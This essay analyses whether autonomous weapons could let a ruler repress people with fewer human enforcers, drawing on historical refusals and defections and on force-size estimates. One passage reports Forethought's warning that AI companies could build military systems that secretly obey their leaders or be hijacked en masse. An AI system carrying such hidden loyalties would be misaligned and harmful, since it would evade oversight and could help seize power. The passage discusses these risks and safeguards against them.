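If machines let a ruler cut his police from 23,000 to 5,000, he could pay each remaining officer more than four times as much from the same wage bill, not counting the cost of the machines. He could also watch them more closely and choose the most obedient, although he can't be sure who they are until he gives an order that people want to refuse.

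Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the 23,000 officers would obey an order to drag peaceful protesters out of a square, and that screening for willingness judges each officer correctly nine times out of ten. About 13,300 officers would pass, which is plenty, and 93% of them would obey. But carrying a limp protester takes about four people, and roughly a quarter of four-person teams would include at least one officer who would refuse.

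Each refusal also takes away a larger share of a smaller force. If 500 people refuse, a force of 23,000 loses about 2% of its members, while a force of 5,000 loses 10%. About 3,450 of the 5,000 would be handlers, and the force needs only a third of those on an ordinary day, so it could manage without the 500. During an uprising it would need all of them, and that is also when they are most likely to refuse.

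Past refusals show how much depends on whether a ruler can find somebody else.

| Case | Who refused or changed sides | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, February 1979 | Air force technicians in Tehran mutinied | Fighting spread, the army declared itself neutral and the shah's last government fell |
| Philippines, February 1986 | The defence minister and a senior general, then troops and helicopter crews | President Marcos fled within four days |
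| Beijing, May 1989 | A general who would not lead his troops against protesters | The army replaced him and killed hundreds of people or more |
| Moscow, August 1991 | The KGB's Alpha unit, among others, would not storm the Russian parliament building | The coup collapsed |
| Israel, 2014 | 43 reservists from the intelligence Unit 8200 refused to take part in spying on Palestinians | The unit carried on without them |
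| Syria, from 2011 | Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted or defected | President Assad held on with chosen units, militias and foreign allies until December 2024 |

The Chinese leadership could replace General Xu Qinxian because it had many other officers, and his own army group took part in the crackdown without him. The plotters in Moscow needed a unit trained to storm a defended building, and had few alternatives. A ruler who relied on machines would be closer to the plotters' position if he kept only a few handlers, and closer to the Chinese leadership's if he kept replacements in reserve. But a larger reserve would make him depend on more people, and the machines were supposed to remove that dependence.

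Assad's survival is the best evidence for the ruler's side of the argument. A smaller force, chosen for loyalty, kept him in power for more than 13 years after the uprising began. But it needed a great deal of help from Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, and when that help ran short in late 2024, his army collapsed in less than two weeks. The loyal units had also destroyed much of the country to keep him in power.

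The Iranian and Israeli cases involve technicians and surveillance staff, whom a mechanised force would still need. The Iranian technicians' mutiny had such an effect partly because the army was already wavering and there were crowds in the streets to join them. Forty-three reservists were too few to stop Unit 8200, and the army could find other analysts. An operator who refuses is fairly easy to replace if software has made the job simple, but a technician who knows how a particular system fails is harder to replace.

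Police and soldiers who have to physically handle people are especially exposed to persuasion. In Manila in 1986, civilians stood in front of the tanks, prayed, and offered the soldiers food. Anyone sent to carry such people away has to come within arm's reach, where they can talk to him.

A ruler could try to stop his own staff from refusing orders by threatening them with the machines. In her post at Duck of Minerva, Roff also suggests that an automated force could intimidate a leader's supporters. The ruler could leave the handlers unarmed and keep a drone over each team. This might work for carrying protesters, because the drone's operator can see whether they reach the van. It would work much less well for a search, because a frightened searcher can look under the bed, falsely report that he found nothing, and be believed.

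The ruler would then depend on the people guarding the handlers. He could split them into rival groups that watch each other, as many rulers have done with their guards and secret police, but every extra group adds staff. Good pay doesn't guarantee loyalty either. Russia's Wagner mercenaries were well-paid professionals, and in June 2023 thousands of them marched on Moscow under their founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, before he called it off.

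A ruler can also come to depend on the people who supply his machines. Forethought warns that an AI company's leaders could build systems that secretly obey them, or that someone with a large lead in hacking could take control of many machines at once. A ruler who dismissed his soldiers because he didn't trust them would have to trust programmers instead. Davidson thinks it may be very hard for a company to keep secret control over hundreds of different military systems, especially if contractors review the designs. Using many systems and having contractors review them would protect the ruler from the company, but it would also take more people to build his force.

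If machines reduce the number of people whose consent a ruler needs, the law could keep that number higher. Forethought tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave only the human army to respond to a domestic uprising. It also proposes that senior officers should be able to command large groups of autonomous weapons only through human subordinates or with the approval of several people. Such rules would give people a chance to refuse even tasks that machines can do alone, such as shooting into a crowd. A ruler might succeed in removing these rules, as Forethought acknowledges, but he would have to do so before he had the force that would make it safe for him.

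### What the ruler wants from people

A ruler who only wants people dead or afraid needs far fewer handlers than one who wants to live off their work.

| Aim | What he can do from a distance | What still takes hands |
|---|---|---|
| Killing people or driving them out | Attack them, cut off supplies | Entering and holding the place afterwards |
| Frightening people out of protesting | Watch them, punish a few | Removing those who sit down anyway |
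| Collecting taxes | Take money from wages and bank accounts | Seizing cash, goods or crops |
| Getting people to work | Count what they produce, withhold pay or food | Bringing back those who leave, clearing a blocked gate |
| Getting information | Read messages, follow phones | Making arrests, searching for papers |

With *k* at 50 and the other values unchanged, a ruler who kills and frightens would need about 10% of today's staff if *h* were 1%, and one who wants all five would need about 37% if *h* were 10%. In a country that now has 23,000 police, that would be about 2,300 people for the first ruler and 8,500 for the second. The percentages for *h* are guesses, but it is hard to dispute that the second ruler would need more people.

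Past campaigns give some reason to doubt that ruling by fear takes few people. Quinlivan notes that India's harshly punitive campaign in Punjab, which human rights groups accused of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, still took 115,000 people. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that armies fighting abroad have needed more troops per inhabitant when they relied on coercion than when they tried to win people over. It also finds that protecting and coercing a population takes more troops than concentrating on the insurgents.

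Those campaigns used soldiers to frighten people, and drones could do some of that with a smaller force. But the two Indian and foreign examples were attempts to govern a place, whereas the Russian drone operators near Kherson only had to make life there unbearable. A ruler who wants a town to keep working can't treat every moving car as a target, because people need to drive to work.

Taxes may take less physical work to collect than anything else a ruler can take from people. A bank or employer can send the money to the state without anyone visiting the taxpayer, even if he refuses to pay. This doesn't work where people trade in cash or grow their own food. If a farmer hides his grain, someone has to find him and carry the grain away.

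Threats can get people to their desks more easily than they can make them work well, because good work takes continued effort. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back to civilians amid widespread dissatisfaction. The regime needed the cooperation of other parts of society to run the country, since its soldiers could arrest people but couldn't do everyone's jobs.

Sensors can show a ruler where someone went and whom he called, but neighbours often know why. Peić, in a dissertation at Emory University, studies states that recruit civilians into lightly armed units to help fight insurgents. The recruits are cheap and bring local intelligence, and in his tests on insurgencies that ended between 1945 and 2006, governments that used them did better. A state that relies on such people has more staff than the formula counts. These people live among those they report on,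 and they can refuse to help by keeping quiet, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Kulveit and colleagues note that rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens, and they expect a similar effect if AI produces most of a country's wealth and tax revenue. Forethought argues that strikes would likewise lose their force if AI could replace the strikers. It cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 if factories made enough of them. Robots would also have to become able to do the work, which the estimate does not address.

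A ruler in that position would no longer need to force people to work in factories or let workers in. He could ignore people elsewhere and keep them out of the places that produce his income, except for the repair crews he would still need.
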